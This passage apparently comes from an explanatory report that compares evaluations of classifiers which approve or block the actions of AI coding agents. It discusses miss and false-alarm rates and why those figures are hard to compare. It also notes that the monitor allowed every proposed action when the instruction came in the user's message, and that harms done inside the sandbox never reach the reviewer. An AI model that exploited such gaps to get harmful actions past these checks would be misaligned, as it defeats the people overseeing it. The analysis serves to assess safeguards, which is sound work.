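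The placement of an instruction can change a test's result. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by telling the agent which action to propose. When this instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every proposed action, presumably because the user seemed to have asked for it. The researchers therefore moved the instruction to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. If a test has the user request a harmful action, the result depends on how the classifier treats consent as well as how it recognizes danger.

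The figures also cover different sets of actions. Only the 81% figure includes actions that skipped the classifier. Auto-review's 90.3% recall applies only to requests that reach the reviewer. In its default setup, most of the harms in Wu and colleagues' tasks would not reach the reviewer because they happen inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer from such actions, but not the project itself.

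False-alarm rates also depend on the denominator. Auto-review refused about 1% of the requests it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic's 0.4% falls between the two, so either company could claim a lower false-alarm rate by choosing the denominator.

Whether a given miss rate is an improvement depends on what the classifier replaces. For someone who has switched off all permission requests, even a classifier that misses 17% of dangers prevents most of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that for someone who reads every command carefully, the same classifier may be less safe. Ji and colleagues had no human reviewers, so their test can't show whether people would have done better. A careful person could have looked up who owned each job, but the paid testers' results suggest that many people would have clicked "approve".

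The companies' tests of their own products gave more favorable results, while independent researchers looked for weaknesses. Neither approach produces a representative sample. Companies also tend to interpret ambiguous figures generously. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 26 checked actions would also have a 10% chance of a block. Only a review of the blocked actions could show how many blocks were correct.
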